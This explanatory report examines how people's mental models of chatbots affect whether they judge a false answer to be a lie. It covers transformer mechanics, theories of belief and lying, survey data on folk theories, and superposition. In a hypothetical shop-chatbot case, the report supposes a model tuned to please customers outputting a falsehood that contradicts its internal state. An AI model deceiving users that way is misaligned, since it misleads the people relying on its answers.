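# How people's pictures of neural networks shape their judgements of AI honesty and belief

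## What a language model computes and what a lie requires

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing and produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Users ask whether a chatbot believes what it tells them and, when an answer turns out to be wrong, whether it lied. Few of them know in any detail how the model works, so they rely on a rough picture of it, which psychologists call a mental model or folk theory, to explain what it does and guess what it will do next. This picture affects how they judge a wrong answer. A user who imagines a database behind the chat window can blame the answer on a bad record, while one who imagines a mind can suspect a lie.

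Checking a picture like that requires some knowledge of how language models work, and some care with the words "believe" and "lie", because philosophers developed their accounts of both with human speakers in mind.

### From text to the next token

A language model is an artificial neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes such a network as a system that learns a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the output.

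Suppose a customer writes to a shop's chatbot, "Can I get a refund on this lamp?" The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this point, the vector for "refund" is the same in every sentence.

Each layer in turn then changes the vectors. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which relies mainly on attention. For each token, an attention step calculates how relevant the other tokens are (in a chatbot, the earlier tokens) and mixes information from them into that token's vector in proportion. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model has to connect "it" with "class", not "student". Each layer runs several attention steps side by side, and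 these can specialise, so that one tracks which verb goes with which subject while another tracks what a pronoun refers to. After many layers, the vector for "refund" can carry a lot of information about the conversation, including anything earlier in the text about lamps and the shop's policy.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces while processing a given text. They are easy to confuse with the weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use and are the same for every customer. The activations depend on the text, so they differ from one conversation to the next. If anything inside the system represents whether this customer can have her money back, it is a pattern in the activations, which the model computes from the text using its weights.

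From the final vector the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The result is

P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_(i−1)),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The usual conversion gives a token with score z the probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z′/T) over the whole vocabulary. T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. The program then samples: it draws one token at random in line with the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation on the longer text. A reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred rounds.

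Sampling matters for questions of honesty because the same network, with the same activations, can give opposite answers to the same question. A single answer is therefore a noisy sign of the state that produced it. If the only possible tokens are "No", with a score of 2, and "Yes", with a score of 1, then at a temperature of 1 the model outputs "No" 73 per cent of the time and "Yes" 27 per cent. At 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and close to zero the program picks "No" practically every time.

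### Training, and what a shop actually deploys

The weights come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words, and computes probabilities for each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is of little use for anything else. A base model that receives the question about the lamp may well continue with three more customer questions, because on many web pages one such question is followed by others.

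Fine-tuning turns the base model into one that can hold a conversation. Developers train it further on selected pairs of prompts and responses, and then on people's rankings of alternative responses, which favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The rankers judge honesty from the replies alone, so they can reward a statement for being true or sounding candid, but they cannot see whether it matches anything inside the network.

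Further training teaches the most advanced models to write out a "reasoning trace" before the answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence against relying on this trace to show the state behind the answer. The logical validity of a trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

A shop that deploys a chatbot typically adds its own instructions, which the customer can't see, before the customer's message. It may also connect a search tool that copies passages from the shop's documents into the text the model processes. A false answer about a refund can therefore come from the model's weights, an out-of-date policy document, an instruction to keep customers happy, or the random selection of an unlikely token.

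### What it is to believe something

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief in the philosophical sense as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. We can believe something without special conviction and without consciously thinking about it at the time. Most people believe that they have a head, for example, but hardly ever think about it. Philosophers disagree about what must be true of someone for them to have a belief.

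On the representational view, a believer has something stored inside that stands for the fact believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for several days, and then mentions it while watching a video about molluscs with their daughter. Something in Kai's memory carried the fact and caused the remark. The representation also has to be available for drawing conclusions and working out how to get what one wants. Fred Dretske, one of the view's defenders, adds that the state must have the function of tracking the fact. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards water with little oxygen. Dretske would grant that the magnets represent a direction, but not that the bacteria have beliefs, because he thinks belief requires a network of such systems, acquired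 partly by learning.

Dispositionalists regard the inner workings as secondary. They hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true, which includes agreeing when asked, showing surprise if it turns out false, and relying on it when making plans. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head.

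One standard objection to this view is that believing something can't consist only of being disposed to say it. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong may keep quiet about it, and a liar goes further and says the opposite of what they believe. More recent dispositionalists therefore also count private reactions, such as silent disapproval, and allow that what a belief leads to depends on the person's other beliefs and desires.

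The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, started from the business of prediction. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do, which he called stances:

- From the physical stance, one works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner.
- From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will do what its design is for. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. The method fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and then only physics will do.
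- From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A player who expects a chess computer to leave her knight alone, because taking it would cost the computer a rook, is using this stance.

Dennett claims that if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, that system is a believer in the full sense. He rejects the view that whether you believe there is milk in the fridge must ultimately depend on a state of your brain, which a good enough physiologist could check even if you kept silent. He still treats belief as an objective matter, but he holds that the relevant facts are patterns in behaviour that only someone who takes the intentional stance can see. His view implies that a sufficiently complicated chess machine has beliefs,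 which he accepts but many readers find implausible.

These accounts call for different evidence about whether a chatbot has beliefs. A representationalist would examine its activations, a dispositionalist would look at what it does across many other conversations, and a follower of Dennett would ask whether ascribing beliefs to it improves predictions of its behaviour. In this report, a belief-like state is an internal state that tracks how things are and guides what the system outputs, whether or not it counts as a belief. Whether language models have full beliefs is contested. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examined both internal representations and dispositions to act, and judged the data inconclusive.

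### Lies, deception, bullshit and mistakes

Asserting something means, roughly, putting it forward as true and inviting the hearer to rely on one's word, though philosophers have no agreed definition. An actor who speaks a line on stage isn't asserting it, because he doesn't vouch for it. An assertion is sincere when the speaker believes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie. To lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement need not actually be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes to be untrue. The comrade happens to be there, so the statement is true, but under this definition the prisoner has lied. Some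 philosophers would disagree, because they require a lie to be false as well. More often, people say something false without lying, as when a politician who mistakenly believes that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction announces that it does.

A statement is false if it doesn't match the facts. A misprinted railway timetable contains false statements, but nobody thinks the timetable believes otherwise. A lie requires a speaker whose own view conflicts with what they say. A speaker who believes a false statement and offers it in good faith makes an honest error. We call it an error because beliefs are supposed to match the facts.

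Philosophers disagree more about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson imagines a student who cheated but tells the dean that he did not. The student does not expect the dean to believe him and does not care, but he knows that the dean punishes only those who confess. Carson counts this as a lie, while defenders of the traditional definition do not. Both sides set a condition on what the speaker believes.

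Deception is usually defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception has to succeed, whereas a lie that convinces nobody is still a lie. It also doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. A householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. A true statement can deceive too. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she saw him last night.

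Some speech also has no particular relation to what the speaker believes. In *On bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) argued that the essence of bullshit is an "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he is trying to lead the hearer away from it. A bullshitter chooses words that suit his purpose without paying attention to whether they are true, so what he says may be true by accident. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the crowd to think he is a patriot and is not trying to give anyone false beliefs about American history.

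### One wrong answer with three possible histories

In a hypothetical example, a shop does not give refunds on sale items. A customer who bought a lamp in the sale asks the shop's chatbot for a refund, and it outputs, "Yes, you can get a refund on this lamp." This is false, and the text the model processed included both the shop's current policy and the customer's question. There are three things that might have been happening inside the model as it processed that text.

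In case A, the network extracted the relevant point from the policy and an internal state registers "no refund", but the output was "Yes". This is a candidate for a lie because the answer conflicts with the internal state. For it to be a lie, the state would also have to count as a belief, or something close to one, and the "Yes" would have to come about in the right way. If "No" had a probability of 88 per cent and the program happened to draw "Yes", the answer looks more like a slip of the tongue. If instead fine-tuning had rewarded replies that please customers, and the network's computation led from "no refund" to a pleasing falsehood, the answer would resemble a lie much more closely, though one could still argue over whether anything in the network amounts to an intention.

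In case B, an internal state wrongly registers "refund", perhaps because the network matched the lamp to the policy's clause on full-price goods. The output agrees with that state, and the mistake happened earlier, so this is an honest error. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could establish this type of mistake in a simpler setting, where a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. If the activations encode "plural", and changing them to "singular" also corrects the verb, researchers have good but not conclusive evidence that the wrong state caused the wrong word.

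In case C, nothing inside the network settles the matter either way. It never connected the policy with the lamp, and it outputs "Yes" because replies to polite requests in shops so often begin that way. This is a candidate for bullshit, and it fits Frankfurt's remark that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances make people talk without knowing what they are talking about. The fit is imperfect, because Frankfurt's bullshitter hides the fact that he does not care whether his words are true, and a network in case C may have nothing to hide. Some views also leave room for calling the answer a lie. Carson holds that not believing a statement can be enough to make it a lie, and Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they assert without qualification something they are agnostic about. On some accounts, a man with no opinion about a bridge deceives someone if he persuades her that it is safe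 when it is not. These accounts concern people who could have noticed that they did not know, and a reader may doubt whether they apply to a network.

The customer sees the same sentence in each case. A complete record of the model's input and output in this exchange, including the policy, would also be identical for A, B and C, so it would not help her decide between them. Examining the activations might help, as might asking the system further questions. For instance, a member of staff could ask it to list the items that do not qualify for a refund. The lamp could well appear on the list in case A, and it should be missing in case B. In case C, its presence might depend on how the member of staff worded the request.

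## The pictures people hold of how a chatbot works

The customer with the lamp has no access to the activations, so she has to interpret the chatbot's answer using whatever picture of the machine she already has. Researchers have studied such pictures by asking people to choose from a list of descriptions and by asking them to describe AI in their own words, and the two methods give rather different results. Journalists, critics and researchers also have pictures, which tend to circulate as slogans.

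### Choosing from a list

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They published the full dataset, and the education scholar Punya Mishra reanalysed it in his blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Most respondents, 86 per cent, knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. When the pollsters asked what the AI is actually doing when it responds to a prompt, the answers split as follows:

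- 45 per cent said it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28 per cent said it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned.
- 21 per cent said it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6 per cent said a human in the background writes each answer.

Mishra counts only the answer about guessing words as correct. That answer describes how the program produces its output, but people can choose it without holding the next-word picture, the belief that guessing words is all a chatbot does. The database answer expresses the lookup picture and is partly right about products that include a search tool, as a shop's chatbot may.

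Another question was about how AI systems learn to write. Of the respondents, 39 per cent correctly said that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33 per cent thought that programmers wrote down rules, and 23 per cent thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Since only 28 per cent chose next-word guessing as the way the systems answer, at least 11 per cent of the sample must have been right about how the systems learn but wrong about how they answer. Perhaps these people imagine that the system keeps the books and websites in an archive and searches it for answers.

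The poll is a limited guide to what people think. Forty-two per cent of respondents had never used a chatbot, and many of them may have had no picture of how one works until they read the options. The four answers also account for the whole sample, and none of them was that the chatbot thinks about the question. Anyone who imagines a mind had to choose another answer, so the poll can't show how common that picture is.

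The 6 per cent who chose a hidden human may not really believe in one. Asked the much easier question of what chatbots do, 5 per cent said that chatbots mainly play video games and another 5 per cent that they control robots. Some people click an odd answer in any poll, out of inattention or as a joke. The shares who chose the database and the script are much too large to explain this way.

Using chatbots does not seem to correct the idea that they look up answers in a database. Among regular users, 44 per cent chose the database and 27 per cent chose next-word guessing, almost the same as in the whole sample. This is perhaps because the text box and fluent reply that a user sees would look the same if a database were behind them.

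Users were no better informed about hallucination, the usual term for a chatbot confidently stating false information. About half (51 per cent) knew what it meant, but 21 per cent thought it meant that the AI "creates images in its mind" and 18 per cent that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Mishra suspects that people who picture a chatbot looking up its answers trust it too much, because they assume that the answer is a verified fact. This is plausible, but it is his own inference. People with that picture could equally be suspicious, since web searches also turn up false information.

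### Describing AI without a list

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent. Robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, were mentioned by 8 per cent, and search engines by only 3 per cent.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) also found that 44 per cent of adults had heard a lot about chatbots, up from 28 per cent in August 2024. These figures show which product people associate with the term "AI" and how quickly it has become familiar, but not how people think it works. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may imagine either a database or a mind behind it.

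Metaphors come closer to answering that question. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans through the online platform Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, roughly a thousand in each of twelve months. They asked participants for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like … because …", and told them that accuracy didn't matter. They discarded some answers, including those that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, and kept 11,790 metaphors.

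A language model then turned each metaphor into a list of numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings got similar lists. A clustering program sorted the lists into 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. The most common metaphors compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent). Assistants and robots each made up 8 per cent, computers 7 per cent and libraries 5 per cent. Another 0.5 per cent called AI a thief, usually because it takes other people's work.

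Search engines and libraries, which fit the lookup picture best, make up about 14 per cent. One participant described a computer that stores data under keywords and brings up the matching data when someone types one. Brains, assistants, children, teachers and friends together make up about 27 per cent, but that total is a poor estimate of how many people imagine a mind, because a word like "assistant" describes what AI does for someone, not how it does it.

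None of the 20 groups corresponds to the next-word picture. At least one participant called AI "a computer predicting the next word", but too few did to form a group. In the Searchlight poll, more than a quarter of respondents chose next-word guessing. That poll came a year or more later and asked about answering a prompt, while Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general. Still, many people who recognise the next-word description on a list probably would not think of it unprompted. If so, the description may have little influence on how they react when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer.

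Cheng and colleagues also measured how far each metaphor treats AI as human. They took a language model that fills gaps in sentences, removed the word for AI, and compared the probabilities of the pronouns that could replace it:

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)].

A metaphor's score, A, is above zero if a human pronoun is more probable than "it" in the same sentence. For example, "AI is a teacher" gets a positive score because "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher". Over the period of the study, the share of metaphors with positive scores rose by 34 per cent. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer. On a separate measure, the warmth implied by the metaphors rose by 41 per cent, but the implied competence fell by 8 per cent.

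The score depends largely on the noun, and people choose human nouns for many reasons, so it doesn't show that a third more people had come to believe in a machine mind. One participant compared AI with a professor "because it always has the answer", which is also what someone with the lookup picture would expect of a database. The school students in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* mixed their pictures in the same way. One wrote that generative AI is like a brain "because it collects data and makes it meaningful".

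People may also use human words for chatbots because they have no others. In interviews for *Where Information Comes From*, from the news and technology research centre CNTI, people in the United States and India lacked a clear vocabulary for what chatbots do with information and fell back on words such as "thinking". A person who says the chatbot "thought" the lamp was refundable may mean no more than a driver who says the satnav thinks the car is in a field.

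Even so, the metaphors are somewhat related to attitudes. Cheng and colleagues could explain 12 per cent of the variation in people's trust in AI from their demographics and how much they used it. Adding the metaphors and the scores raised this to 21 per cent. People who compared AI with a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. It is unclear whether the metaphor affects the trust or the reverse, because someone who already trusts AI will probably choose a flattering comparison. To find out whether a picture changes a judgement, researchers have to change the picture in an experiment.

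*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites two smaller studies. In *Into the black box* (2026), Li, Kim and Lou used focus groups to reconstruct laypeople's folk theories of chatbots, and found that these theories shape the strategies people adopt when using a chatbot. In a user study by Brachman and colleagues (2025), participants confused generating an answer with searching for one. This agrees with the most common answer in the Searchlight poll, which makes it less likely that the lookup picture is just a product of the poll's wording.

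### Where the slogans came from

Commentators often call language models "stochastic parrots", "glorified autocomplete" or "a blurry JPEG of the web". Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, argues that several of these phrases began as limited analogies and later became folk theories. He thinks even researchers who know the mathematics of a transformer can reason from a slogan.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper on whether language models can be too big. "Stochastic" means involving chance. According to Lin, the phrase was shorthand for a broad critique of the models' size, the origin of their training data and the harm that synthetic human-like text can do. Bender and her colleagues also claimed that models stitch together linguistic forms without reference to meaning, as one part of their argument about what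 developers should build. People who use the phrase now often keep only that claim and treat it as a theory of how existing models work.

People also apply the phrase "stochastic parrot" to themselves. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), an overview of research on AI metaphors, mentions a work titled "I am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" as a sign of how widespread the metaphor is.

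The blurry JPEG is an analogy with compression, taken from the title of a 2023 *New Yorker* essay by Ted Chiang. A JPEG file is smaller than the original photograph because compression discards some of the detail. When someone opens the file, the computer reconstructs an approximation, which may contain smudges that were never in the scene. Similarly, training compresses a vast amount of text into a much smaller set of weights, and a false statement would be one of the smudges.

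In this picture, which lies between the lookup and next-word pictures, the model still contains the source material, but only in approximate form. Lin describes the information in the weights as a lossy compression of the training data, but he objects when people infer that a model can produce only degraded copies.

One picture of a chatbot is autocomplete, the phone feature that suggests the next word. Lin doesn't trace this comparison to any one author. He accepts that language models are next-token predictors, but not that this fully describes a system built around one. He traces "bullshit generators" to *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, which uses "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense of indifference to truth. Without that definition, the word is just an insult to the quality of the answers.

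According to Lin, these phrases all become folk theories in much the same way. Someone takes a real feature of the models, such as training on next-token prediction, and treats it as a general account of what any system built on them is or could become.

A weaker version of the next-word picture has also reached teaching material. *How do generative AI tools like ChatGPT work*, an explainer from the University of Central Florida, contrasts predicting the next word with searching a database. It says ChatGPT can be confidently wrong because it calculates probabilities instead of verifying facts. This is a useful warning to students and corrects the lookup picture, but it doesn't explain much about any particular mistake, because the model also calculates probabilities when it gets the answer right. It calculated probabilities in all three versions of the lamp example.

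### Lin's six misconceptions

To show where such accounts go wrong, Lin uses four distinctions. He separates how developers trained a model from what a finished product does, and the probabilities a model has learned from any one sample of its output. He also separates three places where a system can hold information. A shop's chatbot has general knowledge about refunds in its weights, the current conversation in the text it is processing, and the shop's policy in an external document. His last distinction is between competence at tasks and agency, which would involve beliefs, desires and intentions. Each of his six misconceptions ignores at least one of these distinctions:

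1. Models are just next-token predictors or stochastic parrots. This is accurate about the computation, but Lin thinks it misleads when people infer from it what a whole product can do. GeneGPT, a language model connected to genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. It predicts tokens just as they do.
2. Models produce the average of the internet. Here people confuse the learned probabilities with the answers they happen to see. Lin attributes bland answers mostly to product choices, such as a low temperature and fine-tuning that favours safe phrasing.
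3. Models just repeat memorised training data. Lin treats the idea of a giant lookup table as a version of this. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous or standard ones, but most of their output recombines patterns from many sources.
4. A chatbot remembers everything its users tell it, or remembers nothing. The weights stay fixed, but the product may store information about the user elsewhere and insert it into later prompts.
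5. Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core. In fact it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, although some products have separate filters as well.
6. Models think like humans, or understand nothing at all. Lin thinks that both sides of this dispute confuse competence with agency.

The idea of a neutral core may affect how people judge a chatbot's honesty. Someone who imagines one could suppose that the "real" model always knows the truth and that the company's filter makes it lie, and so take every polite evasion as evidence of deceit. But if fine-tuning changes what the network computes about the question, there may be no suppressed true answer. Experiments would be needed to show whether people who imagine a neutral core really reason this way, and Lin doesn't report any.

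Lin also finds traces of the slogans in academic publishers' rules for authors. The Association for Psychological Science warns that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". He objects that this treats the models as mere text generators and ignores products that search the literature or check their results. This seems a little harsh, because the warning is true. His objection is stronger against the claim in the association's policy that the models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. That is a sweeping claim about what goes on in a mind or a machine, and a rule requiring authors to disclose their use of AI doesn't depend on it.

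Lin's own position on belief is also open to dispute. He states that language models lack "unified beliefs or intentions" and cites an earlier paper of his own in support. He also points out that they have no bodies, do not keep learning while in use, and lack the stable internal state that human-like understanding would need.

The word "unified" matters here because a model that contradicts itself from one conversation to the next may lack a unified set of beliefs but could still have a state, within a single conversation, that tracks whether the lamp qualifies for a refund. Goldstein and Levinstein, unlike Lin, left the question of belief open. On Dennett's view, a system need not be completely consistent to count as a believer.

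Lin would reserve words such as "belief" for carefully specified functional roles, and a belief-like state might qualify as one. He concludes that his framework does not settle whether the models genuinely understand or have agency. His taxonomy is therefore more useful for spotting a bad inference from a slogan than for deciding whether a chatbot believes anything. It also doesn't settle whether the next-word picture, taken at face value, rules out belief.

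### Where a false answer could come from

Each picture allows different explanations of the shop's false "Yes". If the chatbot is a database or a script, any lie must come from a person, such as an employee who entered a false record or wrote a misleading reply. If it strictly predicts the next word, nothing inside the system could disagree with the answer, so the answer can be neither a lie nor an honest error. It resembles bullshit, but without a speaker who has a purpose. The machine itself can lie only if it is pictured as a mind.

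The shares for the first four pictures in the table come from the Searchlight poll, as reported on Punya Mishra's blog. The whole last column is inference, because neither the poll nor the study of metaphors tested where people with each picture think false statements come from. The entry for the next-word picture follows the University of Central Florida's explainer, which describes the mechanism but is not evidence of how its readers reason. People also mix these pictures, as in one participant's metaphor of a professor who always has the answer.

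| Picture | How common it is | What is inside the system | Where a false statement can come from (inference, untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 45% | Stored records and a way of searching them | A wrong or outdated record, or a search that returns the wrong one |
| Script | 21% | Prewritten replies and rules for choosing among them | An error or a lie by the person who wrote the reply, or a rule that picks the wrong reply |
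| Next word | 28% | Patterns in how words follow one another | A likely sequence of words that happens to be untrue |
| Hidden human | 6% | A person typing the answers | That person's honest error, lie or bullshit |
| Mind | No such option in the poll; 10% of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected compared AI with a brain | Thoughts, beliefs and perhaps intentions of the system's own | The system's own honest error, lie or bullshit |

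## Why an input-output description does not settle what is inside

People who hold the next-word picture are right about what goes into a language model and what comes out. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. With its weights fixed, the model is a function

f(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = (p₁, p₂, …, p₅₀₀₀₀)

that takes a sequence of tokens, up to some maximum length, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which gives a new function of the same kind. The shop's chatbot produced its whole answer about the lamp by computing f, sampling a token and computing f again, and nobody who studies these systems disputes this.

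It is a mistake to conclude from a network's input-output description that nothing else goes on inside. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. This conclusion leaves out the later stages of training, which reward more than accurate text prediction, and treats the goal that shaped the network as a complete description of what the network does. Also, a mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs, and very different mechanisms can compute the same function.

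### Two ways to add

Two machines that add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 can give the same answers but work differently inside. One looks up 27 + 35 in a table of 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries and outputs 62. The other adds the units, 7 + 5 = 12, writes down the 2 and carries the 1, then adds the tens, 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and also outputs 62. An examiner who can only type in sums and read the answers cannot tell the machines apart, even if she tries all 10,000.

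An investigator can tell a machine that looks up sums in a table from one that adds digits and carries by damaging each of them. If she changes the table's entry for 27 + 35, that sum comes out wrong and the other 9,999 stay right. If she disables the carry in the second machine, every sum whose units digits add up to 10 or more comes out 10 too low, so 27 + 35 gives 52. That happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, so 4,500 sums fail together. The shared error shows that a single part was doing the same job in all of them.

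Neural networks can learn to add either by memorising sums or by calculating them. *Against LLM Reductionism* (Grunewald, 2023) describes an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. At first the network got the training sums right but failed on sums it had not seen, much as a lookup table would. After a lot more training, its errors on the unseen sums suddenly dropped to almost nothing. The researchers worked out from the weights that the network was turning each number into an angle and adding by rotating around a circle, which handles the wrapping automatically.

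The early and late networks gave practically the same answers on the training sums. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, concludes more generally that several algorithms can fit the same training data equally well, so a low loss doesn't show which one training has selected. The algorithms' answers may differ only on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

### Block's machine

The classic argument for looking inside comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues against the view, inspired by the Turing test, that conversational intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

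Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge in a Turing test types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would pass the test, but Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. His machine is an extreme case of the script picture of a chatbot, in which any lie in the output would be a programmer's.

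The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), thinks that Block dismissed the table too quickly. Suppose that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. A mechanical procedure could then convert that program into a gigantic table of replies, much as programmers speed up software by computing results in advance. McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should grant them to the faster version too. But his argument covers only a table made from such a program, and a transcript of the conversation wouldn't reveal how the table was made either.

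*Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, counts against its intelligence. Readers who agree with Dennett that belief is a pattern in behaviour may prefer this view. But the dispute is about what intelligence is, and even someone who cares only about behaviour can accept that two different mechanisms may produce the same replies.

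### Why a network cannot be such a table

Block knew that his machine was impractical. He considered an estimate that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, and replied that the machine only needed to be logically possible because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. The size of the table matters a great deal, however, for a real language model.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different prompts of 20 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^20 sensible prompts. A model with a trillion weights has 10^12 numbers to store everything in, and ten trillion tokens of training text contain at most 10^13 different stretches of 20 tokens. The network therefore has to respond to most sensible prompts without having stored them.

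Language models can reproduce some passages word for word, as Lin acknowledges, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models can memorise only a limited amount. They conclude that language models are not literally "Blockheads", the philosophers' name for Block's machine.

A more careful sceptic can accept all this and say that the network interpolates, meaning it handles a new prompt by blending its responses to similar training examples. This would explain why models sometimes fail when someone makes a trivial change to a familiar puzzle. Block himself thought that a smaller machine, with fewer stored conversations and "a bag of tricks", might do as well as most people. The arithmetic shows that a network must use the same parts for a vast number of inputs, like the machine that carries, but not whether those parts are crude tricks or something that tracks what the text is about.

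### Room for many features

Whatever a network computes about a text has to be encoded in its activations. In many medium-sized models, the vector for each token has 4,096 numbers at each layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that single units in large language models rarely correspond to a single recognisable property, such as whether the text concerns refunds. They suggest that a feature, roughly a property of the input that the network represents, usually corresponds to a direction involving many of the numbers.

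One can think of the vector as an arrow. The network stores a feature by adding a short arrow in that feature's direction. A later layer reads the feature by multiplying the activations by the direction, number by number, and summing the products. If both arrows have length 1, the result is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so perpendicular features don't interfere with each other.

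A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d. That is 0.71 in a plane but about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, where a typical pair is within about one degree of perpendicular. If we allow cosines between −0.1 and 0.1, a standard probability bound guarantees room for about 28,000 directions. Allowing cosines between −0.2 and 0.2 raises that to more than 10^17.

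The drawback is interference, because each active feature slightly changes the readings of the others. With 100 other features active in random directions, the disturbance is typically about 10/64, or 0.16, against a signal of 1. With 4,096 active, it is about as large as the signal. Packing in extra features therefore works only if few are active at the same time. Most topics probably meet this condition, since few passages mention refunds, Mozart and photosynthesis together.

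### Three features in a plane

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, and the smallest interesting case fits on paper. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The cosine between any two of the three directions is −0.5. Elhage and colleagues use a network that computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Here x lists how active each feature is, W has the three directions as its columns, and b is a list of adjustable constants, which we can set to zero. Multiplying by W turns three numbers into two, and multiplying by Wᵀ produces three numbers from those two. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

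| Active features | Readings before the threshold | Readings after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the threshold removes the interference and the readout is perfect. With two, the network still picks out the right features, but at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the output is the same as when none are active.

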